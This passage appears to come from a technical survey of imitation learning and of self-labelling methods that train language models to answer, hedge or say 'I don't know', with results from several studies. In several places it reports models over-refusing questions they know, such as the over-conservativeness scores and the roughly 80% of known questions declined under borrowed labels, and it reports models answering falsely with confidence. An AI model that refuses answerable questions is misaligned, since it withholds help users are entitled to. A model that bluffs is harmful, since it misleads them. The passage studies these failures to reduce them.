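The signal means that the arm is probably wrong, but the off-policy learner becomes more confident in it. If the learner pulls the arm again and gets another minus, its confidence in the arm rises to 95%.

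In the experiments, at some settings of the two error rates, the off-policy learner kept pulling its first arm for all 2,000 steps and was right in only one episode out of five, no better than chance. A small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting where the signals contained any information. It failed only when the signals were wrong exactly half the time, in which case no learner could work out the correct arm.

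The off-policy learner was more reliable when the expert was worse. If the expert in the worked example were wrong 60% of the time, the same minus would lower the learner's belief from 20% to 14%. An unreliable expert's choices are weak evidence, so the learner makes a smaller error when it treats its own choices as the expert's.

Swamy and colleagues also ran simulated robots that had to move at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving the learner a record of its last five steps should have helped it work out the target. The record made performance worse with behaviour cloning but not with DAgger. Their theorems cover a wider class of tasks, provided that the learner can eventually infer what the expert knows from the history and can recover from early mistakes. The theorems describe long-run performance and provide little information about the first few steps.

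### When the missing fact stays missing

A language model answering a factual question from memory is worse off than the on-policy learner with five arms. Nobody tells it whether its first guess was right, so nothing in the conversation reveals the missing fact, as in the slot machine problem with useless signals. A model that can search the web is closer to the solvable version, because the search results depend on the true answer.

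If the imitator never gets the information it lacks, it can at best average over the possibilities, as in Gao's argument about text. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that the resulting policy can even be uniformly random. *RAIL* (2026) shows that the imitation gap disappears if, given what the imitator observes, the expert's action doesn't depend on anything else the expert observes. An expert who answers "Solo" because she has seen the film violates this condition if the model has never come across the title.

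The expert also leaves out the behaviour that the learner most needs. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this point about exploration, since an expert who already knows the way never shows how to look for it. Similarly, an expert who knows the film never says "I don't know" or looks up the title, so running more rounds of DAgger with her would not add those responses to the data.

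### Does interaction help at all?

The case for collecting on-policy data became weaker in 2024, when Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the T² penalty depends on how the learner trains. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), which is the usual loss for language models. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner could represent. They assume that the expert is in this set, a condition called realizability. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the learner's shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

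J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for expected reward instead of cost, R is the highest possible total reward, and n is the number of demonstrations. T does not appear in the formula. The proof bounds the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run, instead of at a single step. They visit the same states until they first disagree, so the error can be measured on either one's states.

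Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions, no interactive method can do better in general. The learner's shortfall can still depend on T through R, or through the size of Π if the learner uses separate parameters for each step, which language models do not. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which Foster and colleagues attributed to the expert becoming more complex.

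Whether interaction helps therefore depends largely on whether the learner can represent the expert. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, had already divided imitation problems along these lines, assuming unlimited data:

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Excess cost of behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
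| Easy | Yes | Not important | Can be driven to zero |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though perhaps rarely | At most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | Can grow as T²ε |

C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues' method can reduce the loss to the order of Tε using a simulator and the recorded demonstrations. In the hard regime, the learner has to query the expert.

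Recent experiments with language models fit this division. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) made an expert by applying reinforcement learning to a small model, so a copy of the original model could certainly represent it. A copy fine-tuned on the expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation brought no further gain. They then fine-tuned a small model on answers to school mathematics problems from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the small model fell well short of it. They prove that this kind of mismatch can limit offline imitation even when T = 1, where errors can't compound.

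Factors other than realizability also matter. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), if the expert makes random errors and the goal is to match an error-free version of it, the data needed grows exponentially with T for offline learning but only polynomially with interaction. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that interaction can also reduce what the learner has to represent. It may be enough to model how good each action is under the expert, without modelling everything the expert does. However, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the learner can't represent the expert, errors grow with the length of the text for any method that adds up a loss over tokens, including interactive ones.

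### Which regime does a knowledge gap belong to?

This theory was developed mainly for control and reasoning tasks, so applying it to a knowledge gap takes some interpretation. In one sense, the expert who answers "Solo" is realizable, since a large network has room for one more film title, and the gap is then a shortage of data. The bound from Foster and colleagues still applies, but log|Π| has to cover every fact that the model might be missing. With F unrelated yes-or-no facts, there are 2^F possible experts, so log|Π| is F · log 2. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to F, because examples about some facts give no information about the others.

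In another sense, the model can't match the expert. Developers usually want fine-tuning to teach a model how to respond, without having to teach it every fact it lacks. If we hold the model's knowledge fixed, no available policy can reproduce the expert's answers, because she uses information the model doesn't have. Spencer and colleagues list partial observability, where the learner sees less than the expert, among the causes of the hard regime. A long answer also meets the other condition for that regime, because an expert who knows the title never writes a wrong one and so never visits the states that follow the model's wrong guess.

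The second interpretation is more useful for choosing uncertainty targets because it describes questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. It also shows the limits of DAgger. Suppose a model can narrow the title down to four equally likely candidates. Any policy will then disagree with the expert at least three times in four, so ε_N is at least 0.75 on such questions. More rounds don't lower this figure, and DAgger guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the best guesser.

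*Better than Your Teacher*, a 2024 study of language-model agents, describes a trade-off in which extra information improves the teacher but can make it harder to imitate.

### Whose states, and whose knowledge?

DAgger changes whose states the expert labels. In round i it collects pairs of the form

(s, π*(s)), where s is a state that learner i visits

The learner affects which states appear in the data, but the expert's label π*(s) depends only on the state. An uncertainty target has a different form:

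(x, g(μᵢ(x))), where μᵢ(x) is the success rate of learner i on question x

The function g turns the learner's success rate into a stated confidence, a hedge or a decision to abstain, so the label itself depends on the learner. A fixed expert who knows the film will write "Solo" in every round, whether the learner's success rate is 0 or 1. To label the learner's uncertainty, she would need to know what the learner knows, and she can't see that directly from the states it visits.

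| Method | Whose states get labels? | Does the label depend on what the learner knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's | No |
| DAgger | The learner's | No |
| Targets from the current success rate | Either | Yes |

An expert can still help by grading answers instead of writing them. For the question about the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*, the expert would mark the model's answer right if it was "Gimli" and wrong if it was "Thorin". Those marks never go out of date, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. For answer-level confidence, the state is the question and the answer, and a fixed expert can label it. If the model could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, DAgger would work without changes.

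But a model that is unsure about the dwarf can't perfectly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It has to give similar confidence to answers that look equally plausible to it, and the right confidence is the share of those answers that are correct. That share depends on which answers the current model tends to produce, so the right confidence again depends on the learner, even though every mark is still true.

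### Why adding up the labels fails

Step 4 of DAgger keeps the data from all earlier rounds. This is useful when the expert is fixed, because old labels are as good as new ones. But when the labels are uncertainty targets, keeping old data mixes labels that were right for different versions of the model.

Suppose a model's success rate on a question is 0.2 in the first round, 0.5 in the second and 0.8 in the third. In each round the developer records the current rate as the target, and then trains the model to state a confidence c by minimising the squared error over all three labels:

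(c − 0.2)² + (c − 0.5)² + (c − 0.8)²

The minimum is at the mean, c = 0.5. But the current model is right 80% of the time, so this target understates its accuracy by 30 percentage points and teaches it false ignorance, even though every label was correct when the developer recorded it. If the success rate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 instead, the target would still be 0.5, and the model would learn false confidence.

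Abstention labels have the same problem. If the rule is to abstain below a success rate of 0.6, the three labels are "I don't know", "I don't know" and the answer. A model that fits them with the logarithmic loss will abstain two-thirds of the time, and at temperature 0 it will always abstain, even though the current label is the answer.

Giving more weight to recent labels helps only partly. If each round's labels count twice as much as the previous round's, the fitted confidence is (0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.8)/7, or about 0.63. To get 0.8, the developer has to discard or replace the old labels.

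This argument is an inference from the way DAgger fits its data, and not a published theorem about uncertainty targets. The closest published result is in Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, who point out that methods like DAgger assume a fixed supervisor. They study one that changes between rounds, such as a person who is still learning to operate a robot. Let ψᵢ be the supervisor in round i and ψ_N the last one. They measure regret, which is how much more loss the sequence of learners accumulates than the best single policy would have. Their theorem states that

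regret against ψ_N's labels ≤ regret against the labels actually used + 4δ · Σᵢ (average distance between ψ_N's and ψᵢ's labels)

δ is the largest possible distance between two labels, and the average is over the states that learner i visits. The last term is the price of changing labels. For a confidence between 0 and 1, δ is 1. In the example, the distances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the extra term is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

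If the success rate then stays at 0.8, the total remains 3.6 no matter how many rounds follow, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. The fitted confidence recovers slowly. After N rounds it is 0.8 − 0.9/N, or 0.71 after ten rounds and 0.77 after thirty. If the success rate keeps changing, the extra term can grow as fast as the number of rounds, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the average regret vanishes. The proof also requires strongly convex losses, although Balakrishna and colleagues found that neural-network learners tracked an improving controller well in simulation and on a surgical robot.

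Their theorem assumes that the labels settle down. Uncertainty targets are less sure to do so, because training on a label can change the success rate that the next label should match. In *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) study losses that change in response to the learner's decisions, and prove that keeping up with them is equivalent to solving certain equilibrium problems.

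## How is a model's own performance turned into labels?

If the right target depends on what a particular model knows, developers can test that model and write the targets from its results. This is self-labelling. The usual pipeline runs once, before fine-tuning:

1. The model answers every question in a training set that comes with reference answers.
2. A program grades the answers against the references.
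3. Questions that the model got right receive a correct answer as their target.
4. The other questions receive "I don't know".
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting pairs.

The reference answers may still come from people or a stronger model, but they are now used mainly to grade the model's own answers, and a fixed expert can do that for any model. Researchers have varied almost every step of this process since 2023.

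### From one answer to ten

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) took one answer per question from the model and sorted the questions by whether that answer matched the reference. In the main version, the training text contains the reference answer, a question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" if the model's answer matched or "I am unsure" if it didn't. A model that missed the question therefore still trains on an answer it doesn't know, which Schulman warned about, though an honest "I am unsure" follows it. A variant replaces the answer with a refusal, and later studies such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) use the name R-Tuning for that variant.

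The first results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on three models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, every model gained less than half a point on topics seen in training. On new topics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 with R-Tuning and 78.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model gained 17 points on MMLU topics seen in training. The team also tried labels based on agreement among ten samples, which need no reference answer.

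In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as known if at least one was right. They compared several ways of writing the training target. The table shows the target each would produce for the question about the dwarf if the model said "Gimli" in three of ten samples. The scores are for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TriviaQA. Prudence is the share of missed questions that the model now declines, and over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct answers that it now withholds.

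| Method | Target for the dwarf question | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Gimli", stated plainly | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in numbers | "Gimli", with a confidence of about 30% | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Confidence in words | "Gimli", after "I'm not completely sure about this, but" | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | "Gimli" three times and a refusal seven times | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

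The first three methods all give unknown questions the same refusal. Yet the models trained to use graded wording for known questions also declined more of the unknown ones, perhaps because they learned from the wording that questions differ by degree. Multisample produced the most refusals, possibly because of its training data. At temperature 0, the setting used for testing, a model that has learned to answer a question three times in ten and refuse it seven times will always refuse. Its effective threshold for answering is therefore about five right answers in ten, whereas the other methods set it at one.

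The same study also tested labels that don't depend on what the model knows. Another copy of the model trained on the same 8,000 questions, but with the reference answer in place of each refusal. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and could answer, this copy's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%, while the Absolute model scored 95.9%.

Cheng and colleagues went to the other extreme and counted a question as known only if all ten of the model's answers were right. They built a separate "Idk" dataset for each model. For a known question, the target is one of the model's own correct answers, so the model doesn't have to learn anyone else's phrasing. By this rule, Llama-2-7b-chat knew 45% of the TriviaQA test questions. After fine-tuning, it gave wrong answers to only 6% of all questions, but it also declined 43% of the questions it knew. The researchers reduced these mistaken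 refusals with a different training method, which used pairs of responses and marked a refusal as the worse response to a known question. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while correct refusals fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

### Llama 3's knowledge probing

In 2024 Meta used a pipeline of this kind to match the fine-tuning data for its open model Llama 3 to what the model had learned in pretraining. The steps were:

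1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3, without the passage.
4. Have Llama 3 grade each answer for correctness, with the passage as reference.
5. Have Llama 3 grade each answer for informativeness.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal as the target.

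The passages replace hand-written reference answers, so the method can produce questions on anything in the pretraining data. Because the fact was in the model's training text, a wrong answer means the model failed to retain or retrieve it. Vague answers don't lead to a refusal under step 6. The method inherits errors in the passages, so Meta also collected a small set of labelled data for sensitive topics on which the pretraining data were often contradictory or wrong.

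Academic work has kept the basic method. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sampled six answers per question, each with a different worked example in the prompt, and counted a question as known if any answer was right. It also checked whether all six answers had the same meaning, then combined the two results into a description of the model's knowledge and added it to the training prompt. At test time, a second model predicts this description from the question alone.

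### How much of the label is luck?

A label depends on the true success rate μ and on which answers happen to come up. If a developer takes n independent samples and requires at least c to be right, then

P(labelled known) = Σ C(n, k) · μᵏ · (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. The formula gives these chances of a "known" label:

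| Rule | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.4 | μ = 0.7 | μ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only answer is right | 10% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| At least 1 of 10 is right | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 5 of 10 are right | 0.2% | 37% | 95% | 100% |
| All 10 are right | 0% | 0.01% | 3% | 60% |

Suppose the developer wants a model to answer only if its success rate is at least 0.5. A question with a success rate of 0.4 should get "I don't know", but if the developer counts a question as known after five correct answers in ten samples, it has a 37% chance of being counted as known. The model then learns to answer without hedging when it is usually wrong. The chance falls to 13% when the developer requires 20 correct answers in 40 samples, and to 3% with 50 in 100. The strict rule of Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, gives "I don't know" to 40% of questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time,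 which may explain part of the false ignorance in their results.

A numerical confidence target has the same noise, but no threshold magnifies it. At μ = 0.4, the fraction of correct answers in ten samples has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/10), or about 0.15. These errors average to zero, so a model trained on many similar questions can still learn the value 0.4. Averaging doesn't fix the yes-or-no labels, because 37% of them would still train the model to answer.

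*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this noise. They built 791,060 questions from Arabic Wikipedia, each in Arabic and in English, and took eight samples per question from five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They called a question known if at least 75% of the answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. When they repeated the test on about 5,000 facts with Gemma-4-12B, 98.9% of the unknown labels, 93.3% of the known labels and only 59.6% of the weak labels stayed the same.

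Developers can use fewer samples on clear cases. When a model's first answer was wrong, the eight-sample label was "unknown" 91% to 97% of the time. For known and weak questions, a label from one sample matched the eight-sample label only 57% to 79% of the time. Aijaz and colleagues therefore suggest sampling each question once and taking more samples only if the first result isn't "unknown", which cuts the number of samples by at least half. The saving depends on their choice of facts, most of which no model knew. On a set such as TriviaQA, where a model may know half the answers, a single wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't know the answer.

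### Temperature, prompts and graders

Even with unlimited samples, the measured success rate depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model gives one-token answers, the correct "Gimli" with probability 0.4 and the incorrect "Thorin" with probability 0.6. Sampling at temperature T makes each probability proportional to its value raised to the power 1/T. "Gimli" then appears 36% of the time at temperature 0.7, 12% at 0.2, and never at 0. Under the rule that one right answer in six is enough for a "known" label, the chance of that label drops from 95% at temperature 1 to 52% at 0.2, the temperature Dong and colleagues used. A label made at one temperature may therefore not fit the same checkpoint when it is used at another. Cheng and colleagues made their labels at temperature 1 and ran most of their tests at 0, so some of their labels probably understate what the tested model could do.

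The labels also depend on the language of the prompt and on whether the model reasons before answering. Aijaz and colleagues found that Gemma-4-12B knew 6.5% of the facts in Arabic and 10.0% in English. When it reasoned before answering, the Arabic figure rose to 9.0%. A developer who makes labels with reasoning switched off and then releases the model with it switched on would train the model to say it doesn't know some facts that it does know when it reasons.

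Graders add errors that more sampling can't remove. If the reference answer is "Honolulu" and the model always writes the name in another script, a program that compares words will mark it wrong every time. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reference answer appeared in the model's text, a method that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA. In a pilot by Aijaz and colleagues, accepting alternative names for the right answers raised the number of English questions counted as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. Even after this correction, their grader disagreed with a language-model judge on 5% to 13% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these errors were right answers marked wrong, so they too make the labels understate what the model knows.

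### Do different probes agree?

Sampling and grading answers is slow, so some developers use a quicker sign of certainty. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six such methods on multiple-choice questions. One uses the probability of the model's answer, and another uses the confidence the model states when asked. The other four involve adding a "none of the above" option, asking the model to reconsider its answer, asking whether it needs more information, and training a classifier on its internal activity.

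The researchers shuffled the answer options, which doesn't change the knowledge needed to answer a question. With Mistral-7B, the answer-probability probe gave the same result in both orders for 75% of the questions. However, of the questions it flagged as unknown in at least one order, it flagged only 28% in both. Adding one worked example to the prompt had an even larger effect on the probe that prompts the model about missing information. The questions flagged with and without the example overlapped by only 2%. The probes were not reliably more consistent with larger models.

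The probes also gave conflicting results. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, the "none of the above" probe and the stated-confidence probe agreed on 7% of Mistral's questions, compared with 54% on MMLU. Agreement as low as 7% can arise only if one probe accepts most questions and the other rejects most, so part of the conflict probably comes from where each probe sets its threshold. None of the six probes grades repeated samples against a reference, so these results are evidence against the shortcuts more than against the basic pipeline. They suggest that a developer should check any shortcut against graded answers from the model being trained, using the same prompts.

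### Reading the label from hidden states

As a language model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A simple classifier can often predict from the hidden state at the end of a question whether the model will answer correctly, before it has written anything. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, used this to clean up training labels:

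1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a grader sorts them into right and wrong.
2. A classifier learns to separate the two groups by their hidden states, x. It computes w · x + b, where w and b are learned, and predicts a right answer if the result is positive.
3. For each of the remaining questions, a program computes the distance from the classifier's boundary, |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.
4. The researchers keep the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary and discard the rest.
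5. Questions on the positive side get the reference answer as their target, and the others get "I don't know".

They called the region near the boundary a grey zone, where a lucky guess or a formatting error can easily determine the label. Their reliability score, where higher is better, combines how well a fine-tuned model answers questions the original model knew and how well it declines the rest.

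| Model and test set | Graded answers | Classifier labels, random questions | Classifier labels, farthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| Llama3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

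Most of the improvement comes from the selection, since classifier labels without it were sometimes no better than graded answers. Training questions farther from the boundary also gave better results. With Qwen on TriviaQA, training on the farthest quarter of questions gave a score of 77.6, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest quarter. Keeping only the farthest 6% lowered the score to 68.1.

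It is less clear that hidden states are needed for this. The researchers also tried a plain filter that samples ten answers and keeps only questions with all ten right or all ten wrong. With Qwen on TriviaQA, the filter scored 76.2, compared with 77.6 for hidden states at the end of the question and 75.6 for a second version of the method, which reads the hidden state after the answer. The advantage of hidden states may therefore be mostly that they save computation, since once the classifier exists, labelling a question takes a single pass through the model and no sampling.

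Both filters also discard useful questions. Some questions are near the boundary because the grader made a mistake, but others are there because the model answers them correctly about half the time. A model trained without these questions never sees an example of how to respond when it has partial knowledge, where a hedge or a confidence of 50% would fit best.

### Recall is not truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic problem with labels from hidden states. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because its training data strongly connect Obama with Chicago. It may also make up a birthplace for someone it has hardly any information about. Both answers are wrong, but only the first draws on something the model has learned about the person.

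To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers collected 12,293 facts from Wikidata and blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence. They called an error associated if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

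Cheang and colleagues then trained classifiers on hidden states to tell errors from correct answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random error, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best classifier scored 0.93 for unassociated errors but 0.69 for associated ones. They conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

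These results are consistent with the gains from removing the grey zone. Unassociated errors were five times as common as associated ones in this dataset, so a classifier that catches only unassociated errors still does well on average. But it would label many questions with associated errors as known, and some may lie far enough from the boundary that An and colleagues' filter would keep them. The model would then train on "Honolulu" as if it already knew the answer. Associated errors were also most common for popular subjects, which users probably ask about more often. They made up 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular.

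Grading the model's answers would correctly label associated errors "I don't know", but the model may still be unable to learn from that label. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, with refusals as the targets for the errors. The model then refused to answer 82% of new questions that produce unassociated errors. When they trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that produce associated errors. Self-labelling depends on the model having some internal sign of when to refuse, and that sign seems to be weak for associated errors.

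### Can one model's labels serve another?

Developers could test one model and reuse its labels for others if the models lacked the same knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues compared models' sets of known and unknown questions using Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of questions in both models' sets by the number in at least one of them. Between models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown questions but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

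Much of this difference arises because the models failed on 67% to 93% of the questions, and large sets overlap heavily even by chance. If two unrelated models each fail on a random 85% of questions, their unknown sets overlap by 0.74 and their known sets by 0.08. The measured overlap was 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level for unknown questions and 5 to 12 times for known ones, so relative to chance, models overlap more in what they know than in what they don't. But reusing labels depends on the absolute overlap. When the researchers retested the same model, its known sets overlapped by 0.87, so the low overlap between different models' known sets is mostly not due to sampling noise.

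When one model did not know the answer to a question, predicting that a second model would not know it either was right 76% to 99% of the time. That is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model knows nothing. For obscure facts, a developer could therefore reuse an existing list of "I don't know" labels and sample the new model on the remaining questions. In the worst pairing, though, 24 of every 100 reused labels would be for questions that the new model knows at least weakly. Reusing "known" labels is much riskier because models differ so much in which answers they know, and the wrong labels would teach false confidence.

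Aijaz and colleagues didn't train a model on borrowed labels, but Cheng and colleagues had done so on TriviaQA, where far more of the questions are within a model's knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on its own labels and on those of two other models of similar size:

| Source of the labels | Right answers | Correct refusals | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
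| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

When trained on Baichuan's labels, Llama declined about 80% of the questions it knew. The borrowed sets contained many "I don't know" labels, which would make any model decline more often, so the table doesn't show how much of the harm came from putting them on the wrong questions. Kang and colleagues kept the number of these labels fixed when they placed them at random, and their model still failed to learn when to decline, so misplaced labels probably do harm even when their number stays the same.

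## How quickly do the labels go out of date?

Self-labelling measures what a model knows before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can change what it knows. Suppose a model fails to name the Han Solo film in any of ten samples, so its target for that question is "I don't know". Later training may teach it the title, or make it better at recalling a title it half knew. The label is then false, and training on it teaches the model to deny knowing something it knows. Alternatively, the model may learn nothing about the film but stop admitting that it doesn't know the title, and invent one instead. In that case the label is still true, even though the model no longer answers "I don't know".

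To find out which has happened, a developer can make the current model answer the question several times and grade the answers:

| Success rate now | The old "I don't know" label | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | False | A new label |
| Still below it, but the model answers anyway | True | More training on the old label, or later training that disturbs the model less |

A label that tells the model to answer can also go out of date. Once a model has forgotten a fact, as happened in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training it to give the plain answer teaches it to bluff.

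### Forecasting which labels will fail

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, set out to explain why self-labelled models refuse questions they could have answered. They blame two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, two questions that produce similar hidden states get opposite labels, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during fine-tuning while its target stays "I don't know". Their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both:

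1. Measure the initial model's correctness μ on every question. For TriviaQA this is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, and for the multiple-choice test MMLU it is the probability of the correct letter.
2. Measure its certainty σ. For TriviaQA this is how similar the ten answers are in meaning, and for MMLU it is how far the probability is concentrated on one letter.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly almost every time. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training.
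4. Measure the copy's correctness and compute the change, Δμ = μ(copy) − μ(initial).
5. Let questions at or above a correctness threshold keep their answers. Below the threshold, label a question "I don't know" only if its correctness fell during rehearsal, and drop it if its correctness rose.
6. Keep the answered questions with the highest certainty and the "I don't know" questions with the lowest.
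7. Fine-tune the initial model on what remains.

The rehearsal contains no new facts, so it is meant to show how fine-tuning alone changes the model. If the model's score on the Han Solo question rises from two right answers in ten to four, standard self-labelling still trains it to say "I don't know", whereas CRaFT drops the question because it predicts that the label will go out of date. CRaFT doesn't relabel the questions it drops, and it doesn't check the labels again once the real training starts.

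The forecast comes from a rehearsal run that differs from the real one. The rehearsal set contains only answers, but the real training set has four "I don't know" examples for every answer. For Llama 3 on TriviaQA, the rehearsal also used an eighth of the real run's learning rate, so it may understate how much training will change the model.

The rule in step 5 is also ambiguous about questions whose correctness doesn't change. The paper's text drops them, while its diagram drops only questions whose correctness rose. A model that gets a TriviaQA question wrong ten times out of ten can't do worse after rehearsal, so Δμ is never negative. Taken literally, the text would discard every question the model always got wrong before rehearsal, even though "I don't know" fits those best. The diagram's version keeps them unless their correctness rises. On MMLU the difference hardly matters, because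 two measured probabilities are rarely identical.

### How much moved

Zhu and colleagues counted how many weak questions, those with correctness below 0.5, improved when they rehearsed Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sets of different sizes:

| Test | Questions in rehearsal | Weak questions that improved |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (5,175 weak) | 200 | 3,318 (64%) |
| | 500 | 3,252 (63%) |
| | 1,000 | 3,571 (69%) |
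| | 1,629 | 3,551 (69%) |
| TriviaQA (42,457 weak) | 200 | 5,102 (12%) |
| | 1,000 | 5,034 (12%) |
| | 3,000 | 5,061 (12%) |
| | 8,000 | 9,553 (23%) |

Any rise in the probability of the correct letter counts as an improvement here. A question that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 has improved, but "I don't know" is as good a label for it as before. A label becomes false only when its question crosses the threshold. The paper does not report how many questions did, and the number could be far below 69%.

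The MMLU result may not reflect new knowledge. With 1,000 rehearsal questions, correctness rose on 69% of the weak questions but on only 13% of the others. The same pattern would appear if rehearsal made the model spread its probability slightly more evenly over the four answer letters, since low probabilities would rise and high ones would fall.

On TriviaQA, some of the movement must be luck. If a model's true success rate on a question stays at 0.3, a second set of ten samples will contain more right answers than the first about 40% of the time. If three in ten weak questions were like this and the model always failed the rest, luck alone would produce the 12%. But luck can't explain the jump to 23%, because sampling noise doesn't grow with the size of the rehearsal set. The model's true success rate probably did change on several thousand questions when the rehearsal set grew from 3,000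 to 8,000.

The labels most likely to go out of date are probably those for questions the model half knows. If it answers a question correctly four times in ten, a small increase in accuracy would take it past a threshold of 0.5. Labels for Unknown facts are probably more stable. Gekhman and colleagues found that their model learned such facts slowly even when it trained on the true answers, and a self-labelled training set never shows the model the answers to questions marked "I don't know".

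### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

A model that refuses more usually makes fewer mistakes but also gives fewer right answers. To combine the two, Zhu and colleagues define a Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). Let c₁ and w₁ be the shares of questions that the initial model gets right and wrong, and c₂ and w₂ the shares after training. They derive the score from areas on a graph of right against wrong answers, and it simplifies to

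THS = c₂ − w₂ · (c₁ / w₁)

The initial model scores zero, and so does a model that refuses questions at random, because random refusals reduce the number of right and wrong answers in the same proportion. A model that gets everything right scores 100%.

The ratio c₁/w₁ acts as the penalty λ from the earlier scoring example, which set the cut-off for answering at λ/(1 + λ). If the initial model answers everything, that cut-off equals the model's accuracy. Llama 3 got 67% of MMLU questions right, so it would raise its score by refusing a question it answers correctly 60% of the time. The score therefore rewards some refusals that most users would call excessive. The penalty also differs between tests. For Llama 3 it is 2.0 on MMLU, 4.1 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 0.7 on Natural Questions.

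THS does have one advantage over scores that sort test questions by what the initial model knew, such as those in *Alignment for Honesty* and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025). It doesn't go out of date, because it counts only right and wrong answers after training. Another solution is to compare against a later checkpoint. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), which deals with models that also read images, adds abstention after task training and counts the losses among questions that the task-trained model answered correctly.

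### Does dropping stale labels cure over-refusal?

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, with refusals calculated as the remainder:

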